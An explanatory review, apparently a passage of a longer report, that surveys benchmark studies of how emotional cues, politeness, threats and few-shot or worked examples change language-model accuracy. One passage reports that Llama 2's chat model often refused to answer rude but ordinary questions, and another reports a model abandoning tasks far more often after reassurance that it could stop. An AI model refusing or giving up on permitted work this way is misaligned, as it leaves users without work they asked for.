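In three of the four models, accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the baseline for every emotion. GPT-OSS lost between 1.3 and 1.8 points with fear, anger and surprise. Happiness raised accuracy in all four models, but by at most 0.23 points, or about three of the 1,319 test problems. Moving the emotional sentence to the middle or end of the question made little difference.

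Paraphrasing the question lowered scores by 1.3 to 7.8 points, far more than adding an emotional sentence did. The paraphrases for surprise did worst in all four models. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to wording that is less familiar to the models. Some paraphrases may also have blurred a number or a condition in the problem, which would explain why the same set did worst in every model. Either way, a study that rewrites a question to make it emotional can find a large drop that has little to do with emotion. This is a good reason to add the cue as a separate sentence and leave the question unchanged.

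Zhao and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the cues being mild or written by a language model. On the medical questions, they compared "I am angry" with "I am very angry" and "I am extremely angry", and did the same for the other emotions. Stronger wording changed accuracy only slightly and not in a consistent direction. Because sentences from a language model might not sound like real feelings, four graduate students also wrote their own cues for 250 medical questions, without help from AI. Qwen3-14B did about equally well with both kinds on the 219 questions that the team could score.

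### Choosing an emotion for each question

An average effect near zero can hide real effects on individual questions that cancel out, as Meincke and colleagues found with "please" and "I order you". If fear cues improve answers to some questions and happiness cues improve answers to others, a system that selected the right cue for each question could gain from both. Zhao and colleagues built such a system, EmotionRL.

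First, they ran every training question with each of the six emotions and recorded which answers were right. They then trained a small neural network to predict from the text of a question which emotion to use. Let $r_k$ be 1 if the model answered correctly with emotion *k* and 0 if it did not, and let $\bar{r}$ be the average over the six. The network's target weight for each emotion was

$$w_k = \frac{\exp\left((r_k - \bar{r})/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{6} \exp\left((r_j - \bar{r})/\tau\right)}$$

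where τ, which controls how sharply the weights differ, was 1. If only the fearful sentence led to a correct answer, fear gets a weight of about 0.35 and each of the others gets about 0.13. If all six answers were right, or all six wrong, every emotion gets one sixth and the question gives no hint about which to prefer. On a benchmark like GSM8K, where emotion rarely changes anything, most of the training questions must be of this kind.

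For a new question, the network picks one emotion and the language model answers once. On the five benchmarks with suitable training data, EmotionRL matched or beat the average of the six fixed emotions, and its gains over the plain question were more consistent.

The average of six fixed emotions is easy to beat, however, because some of them do harm. Always using the least harmful emotion on a benchmark might beat it too. The network also could not leave the emotion out, which might be the best choice for many questions. Still, the result is more encouraging than Zheng and colleagues' attempt to pick a role for each question, which often did no better than choosing at random. The method needs similar questions with known answers and six runs of the model on each, so it is more practical for a company with one narrow task than for somebody typing into a chat window.

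### Praise against threats

Research on language models suggests two opposing predictions: praise might lower accuracy by bringing out sycophancy, a model's tendency to please its users, or threats might lower it by acting like stress. Joshi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Sticks and Stones*, tested both predictions in 28,000 trials on five frontier models from 2026. They wrote down their hypotheses in advance and asked the same questions with positive, negative and neutral framings, on four reasoning benchmarks and at three levels of intensity.

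Neither prediction held. The difference in accuracy between praise and threats was 0.04 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.34 to +0.42), so an average difference of more than about half a point across these models and benchmarks is unlikely. Studies of sycophancy and stress had reported effects of two to five points on comparable tasks.

Both kinds of emotional prompt scored 1.3 to 1.4 points lower than the neutral one, which scored 88.9%. Each gap would be significant on its own (*p* ≈ 0.02), but Joshi and colleagues tested several hypotheses, which makes it more likely that at least one result looks significant by chance. After they corrected for this, *p* was about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The drop may be real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that praise and threats are equivalent.

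If the loss is real, it may occur because any off-topic text slightly lowers accuracy, whether or not the text is emotional. Joshi and colleagues added a control with an irrelevant but unemotional distraction, and the results supported this explanation. They treat the control as exploratory because they added it after seeing the main result.

Their criticism of EmotionPrompt is partly mistaken. They write that its gains came from only 13 to 20 items, but Li and colleagues list 100 samples for most of their tasks. The selection of the best phrase and the very low starting scores are better reasons to discount the 8% and 115% gains.

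### Politeness and rudeness

Politeness is a milder form of emotional cue, and studies of its effects contradict each other. In *Should We Respect LLMs?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese, and had native speakers rank them to check the scale. On 5,700 English questions from MMLU, Llama-2-70B scored 55.11% with the most polite prompt and 28.44% with the rudest, which called the model a scumbag. GPT-3.5 fell from 60.02% to 51.93%. GPT-4 scored about the same at both ends, 75.82% and 76.47%. Its best and worst scores, 79.09% and 73.86%, came from two neighbouring levels in the middle of the scale, so the variation doesn't look like an effect of politeness.

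Almost all of Llama's loss came at the rudest level, since it still scored 51.28% at the second-rudest. A refusal counts as a wrong answer in such a test, and in another of the team's experiments Llama often refused to respond to the rudest prompt. Yin and colleagues found that the base model behind Llama's chat version lost only 3.5 points between the most polite and the rudest prompt, while the chat version lost almost 27. The sensitivity to insults therefore came mostly from the later training, which also teaches a model which requests to refuse.

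The best level of politeness also depended on the language. In Japanese, GPT-3.5 did best at the second-rudest level. In Chinese, it scored lower with the most polite prompt than at any other level except the rudest, possibly because Chinese exam questions seldom include polite requests.

*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) then reported the opposite, that rudeness helps ChatGPT-4o. The model's accuracy rose step by step from 80.8% with very polite prompts to 84.8% with very rude ones, such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" The test had only 50 questions, so the gain is two more correct answers per run on average. Dobariya and Kumar ran each version ten times and calculated significance from the differences between runs. This method can show that ChatGPT-4o reliably answers these 50 questions a little better when the prompt is rude, but not that rudeness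 would help on other questions.

In a follow-up also titled *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) repeated the 50-question test in February 2026 and did not reproduce their earlier result. Accuracy was 82.2% for very polite prompts and 82.6% for very rude ones. The neutral prompt, which had been in the middle, was now the worst at 80.4%. They then moved to 570 MMLU questions and added two extreme tones, one of lavish flattery and one that included threats such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you."

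| Model | Flattering | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 80.8% | 81.0% | 81.3% | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8% | 90.0% | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5% | 72.6% | 70.9% | 67.0% | 64.2% |
| ChatGPT-5-nano | 78.1% | 80.3% | 82.4% | 78.0% | 71.2% |

Threats lowered ChatGPT-5-nano's score by 11 points, more than 60 of the 570 questions, and flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's by 10. These drops are too large to be noise. But threats slightly improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's score. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone may affect how much hidden reasoning a model does or trigger its safety training, but they call this speculative. A simpler possibility is that some replies to threats contained no usable answer letter and were marked wrong.

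The prompts also told the models to reply with only a letter, which may have a larger effect than tone. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), ChatGPT-4o also answered 570 questions ten times, using about 290 tokens per question on average. It scored 88.63% with flattering prompts and 88.47% with very polite ones, a difference of 0.16 points. If these were the same questions, the seven or eight extra points probably came from letting the model write more than a letter.

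Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 1,446 questions from six subjects, using very polite and very rude phrases from Dobariya and Kumar (2025). They averaged ten runs per question and calculated the uncertainty across questions, which is the right way to test whether an effect would carry over to new questions. Very rude prompts significantly lowered GPT's and Llama's accuracy on some humanities subjects but hardly affected Gemini's. When the team pooled the subjects within each domain, most of the effects were no longer significant.

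Studies that rate the quality of answers, rather than check them against a key, also find that the effects depend on the model. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and Chhikara, 2026) found that the effects of politeness varied with the language and the model across 22,500 pairs of prompts and responses. In *Emotional Framing as a Control Channel*, neutral prompts were generally the most reliable.

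### Urgency, guilt and rewards

People also add urgency, guilt or offers of a reward to their prompts. In an informal 2025 test, an independent experimenter placed nine short phrases of this sort before questions to six open models, one small and one large from each of the GPT-OSS, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Compared with using no phrase, flattery raised the median score on a set of Python programming tasks by 3.6%, and a threat to end the session raised it by 2.6%. The standard error, the typical size of the random error in such a score, was about 2.8%, so neither gain is convincing.

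All nine phrases lowered the score on a set of graduate-level science questions. The urgent phrase lowered it most, by 6.8%, but with a standard error of 8.6%. That phrase also told the model to respond immediately and put speed first, which is an instruction as well as an emotional cue and might cut the model's reasoning short.

In one phrase, the user promised to share notes with the model in return for its help, the closest this test came to offering a tip. With this phrase, the score fell by 4.0% on the science questions and by 6.4% on TruthfulQA, and rose by 1.3% on programming. Each model answered the performance benchmarks only once per phrase, so these results are at most weak evidence that promising a reward doesn't help much.

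The GPT-OSS models did worse with every phrase except an instruction to take a deep breath. This roughly agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that GPT-OSS was the most sensitive of their four models on GSM8K.

### Where the results conflict

The 2023 gains and the 2026 null results conflict mostly because the data were summarised differently. In Li and colleagues' table, emotional phrases made little difference on average to human-written prompts without examples, the setting closest to the later tests. The average gains were larger with weak prompts or with examples, neither of which Zhao and colleagues tested. Emotional phrases might therefore still help when a prompt is poor, although rewriting the prompt would be the more obvious remedy.

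Studies of rude prompts have produced conflicting results partly because they test different kinds of rudeness. Calling a model a scumbag is likely to trigger a refusal, while doubting that it can solve a problem is not. The performance of Llama 2's chat version collapsed when prompts included that kind of insult. Dobariya and Kumar's results suggest that some newer models, particularly the small, cheap ones, still react badly to extreme wording.

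Joshi and colleagues found almost no difference between praise and threats, which is harder to reconcile with ten-point losses from flattery or threats. Their frontier models may be less sensitive than ChatGPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Individual models in their test may also have reacted strongly in opposite directions, with the average hiding the effects, as it would if Dobariya and Kumar's four models were pooled. The pooled result rules out a general rule that threats beat praise or the reverse, but anyone who depends on a particular model would have to test that model.

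Emotional wording can also change what a model does without making its answers more or less correct. In *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, Santana and Vico (2026) gave a small model a tool that never worked. When they told the model warmly that the failure wasn't its fault and that it could stop, the share of tasks it gave up on rose from 8% to 36%. The same words in scrambled order had no effect.

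## Benchmark tests of few-shot examples with short answers

Unlike role instructions and emotional cues, few-shot examples contain information about the task. A news story labeled "Sports" shows that "Sports" is one of the labels, how to write it, and what kind of story it covers. How much examples help therefore depends on how much of this the model would have got right without them.

### GPT-3 and the need for examples

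Few-shot prompting became popular with GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI. Like any base model, it depended on the prompt to show that a short answer should come next.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, compared prompts with only an instruction, prompts with one example, and prompts with as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that GPT-3 had to answer from memory, accuracy was 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, the corresponding scores were 81.5, 84.0 and 85.0 out of 100.

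GPT-3 must already have stored the facts behind its extra correct answers on TriviaQA, because one trivia question rarely contains the answer to another. The examples presumably made it more likely to give those answers in the short form that the scoring required. On both benchmarks, the first example accounted for more than half of the total gain.

In 2020 tests across 42 benchmarks, larger models gained more accuracy from many examples than smaller models did. Among instruction-tuned models, the larger ones often gain less, since they usually give a usable answer without any examples.

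### From no examples to eight

Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, had five instruction-tuned models sort 200 news articles into World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. They measured the results with the F1 score, which is standard for this kind of task. For one category, it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where precision *P* is the share of articles labelled Sports that really are about sport, and recall *R* is the share of sports articles that got the label Sports. A model that labels everything Sports has perfect recall but poor precision. The table gives the average over the four categories, on a scale from 0 to 1.

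| Model | No examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

A single example raised the score of the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.53 to 0.86. One article can't teach a model much about news, so the model could probably sort the articles already and needed the example to show it an answer format the scoring program could read. The gains for Gemini and GPT-4o mini were not statistically significant, and Dwivedi and Soni estimate that detecting gains of that size would have taken about 700 articles.

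The two larger Llama models did best with no examples. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that examples lead the 70-billion-parameter model to give longer, more deliberate replies, but weaknesses in their test could also explain much of the drop in performance. For example, with only one, two or three examples, at least one of the four categories has no example, which may push a model towards the categories it has seen.

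The other weakness is how Dwivedi and Soni scored the replies. Their first scoring program failed to find a label in 76% of Llama 3.3 70B's replies when the prompt had five examples, which gave a score of 0.26 instead of 0.79. The revised program counts the first category name anywhere in a reply as the answer, so it could count the word "business" in an explanation. They also cut replies off at 20 tokens, and the wordy reply they quote as typical is longer than that. Some of the remaining loss may therefore also be a scoring error.

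### Over-prompting

In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) use the term "over-prompting" for adding so many examples that the answers get worse. The researchers, from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, had seven models sort software requirements into functional ones, which describe what a program must do, and non-functional ones, which cover qualities such as speed or security. The prompts contained up to 160 examples, chosen by one of three methods.

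Random sampling ignores the requirement that the model has to classify. Semantic embedding uses a separate model to turn every sentence into a vector and picks the examples whose vectors lie closest to that of the new requirement. TF-IDF also compares vectors, but it builds them from word counts. The weight of a word *t* in a sentence *d* is usually

$$w(t,d) = \text{tf}(t,d) \times \log\frac{N}{\text{df}(t)}$$

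where tf is how often the word occurs in the sentence, *N* is the number of sentences and df is the number of sentences that contain the word. In a collection of 500 requirements, a word that occurs in all of them gets a weight of zero, because log(500/500) is zero. A word that occurs in only five gets a high weight. TF-IDF therefore tends to pick examples that share rare words with the new requirement.

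Tang and colleagues also balanced the classes, because a random draw from an uneven collection may contain no examples of rare classes. They went through the classes in turn, taking one example from each, until they had enough.

Choosing examples by TF-IDF gave the best results for six of the seven models. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, did best with random examples and performed poorly once a prompt had more than 20. On the larger of the two datasets, most models peaked at roughly 5 to 20 examples. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B then slowly declined, DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, and Mistral 7B kept improving. Llama 3.1 8B reached an F1 score of 95% with 10 to 20 well-chosen examples, which casts doubt on its collapse at eight examples in Dwivedi and Soni's test.

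Sorting requirements into 12 finer categories produced larger differences. Scores for the two Llama models and Gemma fell steeply as the number of examples grew, and Llama 3.2 3B began to assign several labels to a single requirement. The GPT models' scores fell only slightly, while DeepSeek-V3's still rose between 120 and 160 examples.

GPT-4o scored 76% on these categories, against 92% for DeepSeek-V3. Tang and colleagues suspected that the labels, which followed a 2011 industry standard, conflicted with GPT-4o's more recent training data. They relabelled the requirements under the 2023 version, with nine categories, and GPT-4o then scored 90.5%, the highest of the seven models. Every model also reached its best score with fewer examples than before. This fits the idea that examples matter less when the labels match what a model has already learned, although having fewer categories also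 makes the task easier.

Much longer prompts can also reduce accuracy. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, found that the accuracy of four small models rose, peaked and then fell as they added examples. They tested up to 1,300 examples with two Qwen2.5 models built for long prompts, and accuracy dropped sharply beyond 900. Their examples were mathematics problems, which are far longer than labelled sentences, so 900 isn't a general limit.

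The reason more examples hurt is less clear. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports that adding good examples raised accuracy at first but then pushed it below that of a prompt with none, and attributes the drop to length alone. In a test like the Siemens one, however, a program picks the most similar examples first, so each additional example resembles the question less and the prompt becomes less relevant as it gets longer.

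### Hundreds and thousands of examples

Newer models accept prompts long enough to hold hundreds or thousands of examples, and research on this approach, called many-shot learning, has often found continued gains. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh et al., 2024) did much to establish the approach, and researchers cite it as evidence that more examples improve performance, with diminishing returns. It also found that repeating the same examples doesn't necessarily help, so the gains seem to depend on having different ones.

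Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found that accuracy kept rising with thousands of examples on many datasets with a large number of labels. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reported a similar result in tests with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro's performance rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples on nine of ten datasets, so going from 10 to 20 examples would help about as much as going from 100 to 200. GPT-4o improved on most of the datasets, but less steadily.

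The number of labels explains part of the conflict with over-prompting. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotions, most models gained little beyond 16 to 32 examples when there were two labels, but were still improving at 128 when there were many. Twenty examples provide ten for each of two labels, but leave at least 57 of 77 labels without one. The peak at 5 to 20 examples in the Siemens study came from a task with two labels.

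The effect of adding examples also depends on the task. In *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (2024), Gemini's accuracy rose steadily with more examples on dialogue labelling and on tasks that depend mainly on knowledge. It did not improve on two tasks that needed more reasoning, including one about tracking objects, possibly because short answers to such problems show the result without the steps.

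### Similar, random or balanced examples

When a prompt has only a few examples, it usually helps to choose ones that resemble the question. Bertsch and colleagues found that this worked very well in short prompts but added less as the number of examples grew. Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, saw the same pattern when they gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash up to 200 examples. On a task with 50 question types, random examples kept improving the results up to 200, while similar ones brought almost no further gain after the first 50 because the most useful ones come first.

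Similar examples didn't always help. On a benchmark about when and how to use software tools, accuracy with similar examples was the same as with no examples, but random examples raised it. Random examples are probably more varied, which could matter when a task requires knowing the range of options.

Similar examples are also expensive, because each question needs its own prompt. With a fixed set, a provider can process the examples once and reuse the stored result, a method called caching. Golchin and colleagues estimate the cost from the way a model compares tokens with each other. A new prompt of *n* tokens costs about *n*², while a prompt with *c* stored tokens and *m* new ones costs about

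$$c\,m + m^2$$

If the question is as long as one example, a new prompt with 200 similar examples requires computation proportional to 201², or about 40,400. A prompt with 180 stored examples, 20 similar ones and the question requires 180 × 21 + 21², or about 4,200, which is about a tenth as much. Golchin and colleagues found that this mixture matched similar examples alone wherever those did best, and did better than them on two of the four datasets.

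When a prompt has very few examples, the labels that happen to be included can also bias the answers. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, tested this on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. For instance, "I never knew the man" contradicts "I knew him and liked and respected him". They gave five small models between 0 and 15 examples, drawn at random ten times.

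They computed the model's probability for each permitted label and took the most probable one as its answer, instead of reading a written reply. This rules out the format problems that affected the news test, so any gain must come from the choice between labels. The table shows F1 scores on MNLI, which has three labels, and SciTail, which has two and uses science questions.

| Model | MNLI, no examples | MNLI, best setting | SciTail, no examples | SciTail, best setting |
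|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.40 | 0.45 (1 example) | 0.32 | 0.57 (15 examples) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.69 (1 example) | 0.78 | 0.87 (1 example) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.72 (10 examples) | 0.73 | 0.73 (2 examples) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.81 (15 examples) | 0.84 | 0.86 (10 examples) |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.51 | 0.81 (15 examples) | 0.41 | 0.75 (5 examples) |

Choosing the best setting after seeing the scores inflates the small gains, as it did for emotional phrases, but Phi-4-mini's gains of about 0.3 are much too large to be explained this way. Dikaios and colleagues conclude that a few examples generally do as well as many. Their results are more mixed, since 10 or 15 examples gave the best score in seven of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The best number depended mostly on the model. Llama 3.1 did best with one example on every dataset, and Gemma did best with 10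 or 15.

When the prompt had only one example, its label often mattered. For four of the five models, an example in which one sentence follows from the other usually worked best, and Mistral's scores hardly depended on the label. Dikaios and colleagues measured the bias with total variation distance, the smallest share of a model's answers that would have to change for its mix of labels to match the correct one. For Llama 3.1 on MNLI, the distance was 14% without examples, under 1% with an example where one sentence follows from the other, and 30% with an example where the sentences are unrelated.

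The effect was even stronger in Phi-4-mini. After a single example on MNLI, its answers collapsed into one label, and its scores stayed low until the prompt had at least eight examples. A user who tried only one or two with this model would have concluded that examples are harmful. In *Abstracting Cross-Domain Action Sequences into Interpretable Workflows* (2026), one example per category also lowered the F1 score slightly. Three examples raised it from 0.84 to 0.89 and five raised it to 0.90, but 10 or 20 lowered it again. Including an example of every label is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't guarantee better results. The order of the examples can matter too, although Bertsch and colleagues found that it matters less in long prompts.

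### Examples for models that already reason

Most of these tests required an immediate answer. Thieffry and Martinc (*Assessing Readability with LLMs*, 2026) also tested models that reason before answering. They asked five open models to rate the difficulty of texts on scales of 3 to 13 levels, such as school grades. The texts came from three English collections and one of Slovenian schoolbooks, and the prompts had zero to three examples per level.

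The main measure was Spearman's rank correlation between a model's ranking of the texts and the ranking by human experts. It is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. Averaged over all models and collections, the correlation was 0.603 without examples, 0.646 with one example per level, 0.640 with two and 0.634 with three.

Going from no examples to one per level raised the correlation by 0.080 when models gave a rating straight away, but by only 0.016 when their built-in reasoning mode was on. Turning on reasoning on its own also helped more than just adding examples. On the Slovenian texts, for instance, Qwen3.5-9B reached a correlation of 0.876 with reasoning and no examples, but 0.808 with three examples per level and no reasoning.

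Examples still helped reasoning models choose the exact level. For accuracy and F1, the gain from the first example was only about 1.3 times larger without reasoning than with it. A model can put texts in the right order but assign the wrong levels. If it rates every text exactly two grades too high, its rank correlation is perfect and its accuracy is zero. Examples seem to show where each level begins and ends, which a model can't easily work out through more reasoning. This fits the finding that accuracy kept rising up to three examples per level in every collection, even after the rank correlation had stopped improving.

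Some of these differences may be noise. Thieffry and Martinc ran their best configuration twice on the same 567 texts, with different hardware and prompt limits. With one example per level, 23% of the ratings changed and the correlation changed by 0.122, far more than the 0.016 gain for reasoning models. The averages over several models and collections should vary less, but the paper gives no confidence intervals for them.

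The correlation on Newsela, a collection of long news texts with 11 grade levels, may have fallen because some prompts were too long. Three examples per level add up to as many as 33 articles, and for a quarter of the texts, at least one prompt was so long that the software cut off part of the text to be rated. On the collection with the shortest texts, where this never happened, the correlation rose with every added example, from 0.553 to 0.642.

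### Tasks where examples still help

Examples are most useful when the model can't otherwise know what the labels mean. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) uses tasks in which models sort questions and customer queries into numbered categories. One set has 77 kinds of online-banking query, and a model can learn what category 14 means only from the examples. Without them, it would guess correctly about once in 77 tries.

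Company ticket codes and in-house grading scales are realistic versions of this problem, but many come with written definitions, which can partly replace examples. Thieffry and Martinc included a definition of each reading level in their main prompts. Removing the definitions lowered the rank correlation by between 0.013 and 0.133, depending on the model, which is roughly as much as a first example raised it. Examples are therefore most likely to help where the definitions don't settle borderline cases.

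Fox, Robles and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment*, tested few-shot examples with a specialist scale that sorts school mathematics tasks into four levels by how much thinking they demand. Both AI tools already had the written guide to the levels. Adding two examples per level raised Gemini's score from 7 to 8 correct out of 12, and that of Coteach, a tool for teachers, from 6 to 9. This is very weak evidence, because Coteach had scored 9 without examples seven weeks earlier, and six of Gemini's answers had switched between right and wrong over the same period with no change to the prompt.

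Examples can also help models apply unfamiliar rules. In *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning*, Fioravanti, Zavatteri and colleagues (2026) asked models to do arithmetic with addition before multiplication, so that 3 + 2 × 4 equals 20. On the simplest expressions, ten examples raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy from 63.5% to 90.5%, although the prompt already stated the rule. The examples included the intermediate steps, which may account for part of the gain. A version of the model with built-in reasoning improved from 94.7% to 97.5%.

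Examples also help models follow fixed formats, as they did for Llama 3.1 8B on the news articles, but developers can now enforce a format without them. Thieffry and Martinc used software that lets a model output only a permitted label, so the gains that remained in their study must have come from information about the levels themselves.

Small models often gain the most from examples, but they are the most likely to fail when a prompt has too many. With 15 examples, Llama 3.2 3B's score on SciTail rose from 0.32 to 0.57, but on the Siemens requirements its score fell from the first examples onward. For a large instruction-tuned model and a familiar set of labels, the evidence suggests small gains at best.

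## Worked-solution examples and reasoning models

Worked-solution examples show the steps as well as the answer, so they might help a model solve problems it would otherwise get wrong. They seemed to do this in 2022 and became a standard part of testing new models, but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is much less favourable.

### The gains of 2022

Wei and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 as chain-of-thought prompting, placing a few problems with handwritten step-by-step solutions before the real question. Models of that time tended to give the final answer directly, and the examples led them to write out the steps first (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, 2026). Kojima and colleagues then showed that the sentence "Let's think step by step" could produce part of the gain without any examples.

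Writing the steps first helps because a model computes each new token from everything written so far. Pushkin and colleagues illustrate this with a word problem. Someone has 10 litres of orange drink that is two-thirds water, spills one litre, and adds the rest to 15 litres of pineapple drink that is three-fifths water. The mixture contains 6 + 9 = 15 litres of water. Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, began its reply with "16 liters", worked out the correct 15, then returned to 16. Mathstral, a model trained specifically for mathematics, wrote the steps first and ended with 15.

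On GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B solved 67.3% of the problems from the question alone. It solved 81.4% when its reply started with "Let's think step by step", about the same as the 80.3% it reached at best with worked solutions from the benchmark's training set.

### Models that already write out the steps

Newer models usually write out the steps of a mathematics problem without being asked, so worked examples have less to add. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether worked examples still help instruction-tuned models such as the Qwen2.5 family. They used GSM8K and MATH, a collection of competition problems. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box.

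When Cheng and colleagues scored the boxed answers on GSM8K, the prompt without examples beat all the others. The examples had seemed to help under common scoring programs, which take the last number in a reply as the answer and so can mark a correct boxed answer wrong if another number follows it.

They also replaced parts of the examples with "xxx" while still using the old scoring program. Scores fell as they replaced the questions, then the solutions, and finally the closing phrase "So the answer is". With everything replaced, scores were back to the level of a prompt without examples. The models had been learning from the examples how to present an answer so that the program could read it.

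With the corrected scoring, Cheng and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing eight examples. The results were mostly no better than with no examples, and often worse. One method scored about 0.2 percentage points higher on GSM8K with four or six examples, a difference of two or three problems out of 1,319. On MATH, nearly every version with examples did worse.

The older and weaker models Llama 2 7B, the original Qwen 7B and Llama 3.2 1B did improve significantly with examples, even under the corrected scoring. Qwen2.5 1.5B did not, although it is far smaller than the two 7B models. The 2022 and 2025 results are therefore compatible, because the benefit of examples depends on whether a model has already learned to write worked solutions in training.

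Because the standard examples might be too easy for strong models, Cheng and colleagues tried solutions written by two stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. These worked better than the standard examples and, in a few settings, slightly better than no examples. But replacing half of the words in the examples with "XXX" barely changed accuracy in most settings, so the tested models were probably making little use of the content.

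Pushkin and colleagues found that worked examples can also hurt performance. They tested three models from 2024 on GSM8K with 1 to 16 randomly chosen examples and averaged the results of ten runs. The examples were either solutions from the benchmark's training set or correct solutions that the same model had written. The table gives the best score for each kind of example.

| Model | Question only | "Let's think step by step" | Solutions from the benchmark | The model's own solutions |
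|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 91.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% | 84.4% |

Mathstral lost almost ten points when the examples used solutions from the benchmark. Pushkin and colleagues think that imitating an unfamiliar style and format distracts a model from the problem. The last column supports this, since nearly all of the loss disappears when the examples are in the model's own style. Even then, Mathstral did no better than with "Let's think step by step" alone.

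Adding worked solutions lowers Qwen2.5's accuracy by less than the paper reports. The text gives 83.4% as the model's highest score with solutions from the benchmark, but the paper's results include 87.6% with four examples, only one point below the score with the question alone.

Format problems can also make examples look more useful than they are. GSM8K's solutions end with four hash signs and the answer, and one scoring program looked for that pattern. With one example, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0%, because the program found no answer in 96.5% of its replies. When the researchers had the model restate only its final number, the same solutions scored 86.9%. With 16 examples, the program's score rose to 81.1%, but the score from restated answers fell to 84.5%. Someone using only the program would have seen a large improvement, even though the solutions had become slightly less accurate.

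The three models are about the same age, so the study can't show that this happens "as LLMs improve", despite its title. Qwen2.5 was the most accurate of the three and Mathstral lost the most, so the harm seems to depend on specialised training in mathematics more than on general ability.

*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* includes a similar comparison for three newer small models. The examples were three randomly chosen model-written solutions that had led to correct answers. Compared with a request to solve the problem step by step, they lowered accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 87.5% to 68.1% for Ministral 3 8B and from 83.2% to 79.8% for Qwen3-8B, but raised it from 67.7% to 77.9% for Gemma 4. Across five kinds of task, including following instructions and finding information in a long text, the examples raised the score in 7 of 15 combinations of model and task and lowered it in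 8. Gemma 4 had the lowest MATH score without examples, which fits the idea that weaker solvers gain more, but three models are too few to establish that.

### DeepSeek-R1's solutions as examples

Some developers already advised users to try reasoning models without examples, but it was unclear whether the problem was the use of examples or their quality. Most had come from people or weaker models, and a reasoning model might write better solutions than the ones in its prompt. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models much better examples. These came from a collection of 114,000 questions with long, high-quality solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, including its reasoning. For each test question, a program found the most similar questions in the collection and put them in the prompt with their solutions.

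Three of the five models were small Qwen3 models. The other two, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, were trained to reason using DeepSeek-R1's output. The tests were AIME 2025, a competition for strong high school students, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Every model scored lower on both tests when given examples, and lower still when given more. On AIME, one example lowered scores by roughly 6 to 16 points and three examples by up to 35. On GPQA, one example lowered scores by 1 to 5 points and three by 4 to 8. An unfamiliar style can't explain the drops, at least for the two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, because the examples were the same kind of text as their training data.

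To locate the damage, Wang and colleagues split a reply into a reasoning trace *z* and a final answer *y*. For a question *x* and a set of examples *D*,

$$p(y, z \mid x, D) = p(z \mid x, D)\; p(y \mid x, z, D)$$

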